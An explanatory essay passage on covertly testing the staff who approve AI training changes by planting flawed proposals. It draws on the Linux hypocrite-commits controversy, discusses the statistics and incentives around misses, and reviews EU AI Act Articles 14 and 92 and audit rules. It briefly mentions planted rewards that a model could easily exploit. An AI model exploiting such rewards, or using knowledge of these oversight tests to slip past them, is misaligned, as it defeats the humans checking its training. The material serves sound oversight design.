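Secrecy protects the result, but the people being tested have interests too. A dispute over Linux, the open-source operating system, concerned what testers owe them. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021) describes the study. The maintainers hadn't agreed to take part, and the researchers hadn't asked the project's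 leaders for permission.

Critics objected that the researchers had deceived people, wasted their time and put users at risk. The researchers replied that they were studying the review process, not the maintainers. They said that as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, they had revealed the flaw and supplied a correct version, so no flawed code from the study went into Linux. The university's ethics board had decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects. That decision is hard to defend, because the study tested whether human reviewers would notice a flaw.

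In April 2021, another member of the research group sent some poor-quality patches. The group said the patches came from a different project, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment. He banned contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The university suspended the research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's past contributions. Because most were sound, much of the disruption fell on people who had nothing to do with the study.

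The researchers said they hadn't asked for permission because asking would have put the maintainers on the lookout for flawed patches. But they could have asked the project's leaders to approve the study and, months in advance, invited maintainers to join without revealing any dates. In the radiology study, getting consent didn't reveal which mammograms were planted.

Approvers at an AI company are employees, so they may not feel free to refuse to take part. The company should at least tell them that it runs covert tests, who will see the results and what the consequences could be. It should also let them dispute a flaw before recording a miss, because some planted flaws may not be real flaws, as in *Tampered ML*.

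### What to do about a miss

A few misses are poor grounds for disciplining an approver. Suppose eight approvers each catch 75% of flaws in the long run, and each sees five planted flaws. Each has a 37% chance of missing two or more, so about three of the eight would look worse than the others through bad luck alone.

Punishment also gives approvers the wrong incentives. If they could lose their jobs over a miss but face no penalty for a needless rejection, they will reject whatever they are unsure about. They will also have more reason to warn each other about tests. Discipline makes more sense for misconduct that the company can prove in other ways, such as passing on test dates or repeatedly approving proposals without opening them.

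Using the results for training is less risky. The testers can show an approver the missed flaw while the approver still remembers what they read and why they approved the change. The approver will recognise that flaw next time, so the testers need a new one to find out whether the training helped.

The results are most useful for improving the approval process. In the 2015 licence test, staff were able to issue a licence without completing the required steps. Others could have done the same, so treating the miss as one official's carelessness would not have fixed the problem. For training changes, review software could block approval until the approver has run the required checks.

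Even one serious miss can justify acting on the approval process, although it is weak evidence about the approver. The NRC suspended licensing after a single bogus company got a licence. If an approver lets through a planted reward that a model could easily exploit, the developer should hold similar changes and have someone reread those it recently approved, because an unplanted flaw may have got through in the same way.

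### What the law requires

The part of the European Union's AI Act closest to this subject is Article 14, on human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

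Article 14 of the EU AI Act neither requires nor forbids planted-flaw tests, so a provider could comply without measuring how many errors overseers catch. The article concerns oversight of high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't generally cover a developer's internal approval of training changes. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

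Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them, including their source code. That access could help an inspector write realistic flaws. But the article covers evaluating models and doesn't expressly let an inspector put false proposals in front of a company's staff.

Audit laws, such as the one in Illinois, raise the same problem of access. An auditor who can only read records and interview staff can confirm that people approved the changes, but can't tell which flawed changes they would have stopped. Unless a law requires covert tests, an audit may not include any. A public registry of auditors, which California lawmakers have considered, could help a developer find a qualified auditor, but registration alone wouldn't give the auditor access to the review queue.

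A developer doesn't need an AI law to authorise tests of its own approvers, though employment law may restrict how it runs them. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in the use of technical systems that monitor employees' performance.

The most promising route for an outsider is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator inside the company could learn what real proposals look like and who approves them, which is difficult from outside.

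A planted-flaw test, however, needs more specific commitments than a general pledge of access. The company would have to let the evaluators submit proposals through ordinary accounts, read the approvers' decisions and reasons, and confirm that no planted change can run. It would also have to agree not to tell the approvers or their managers when the tests will take place.
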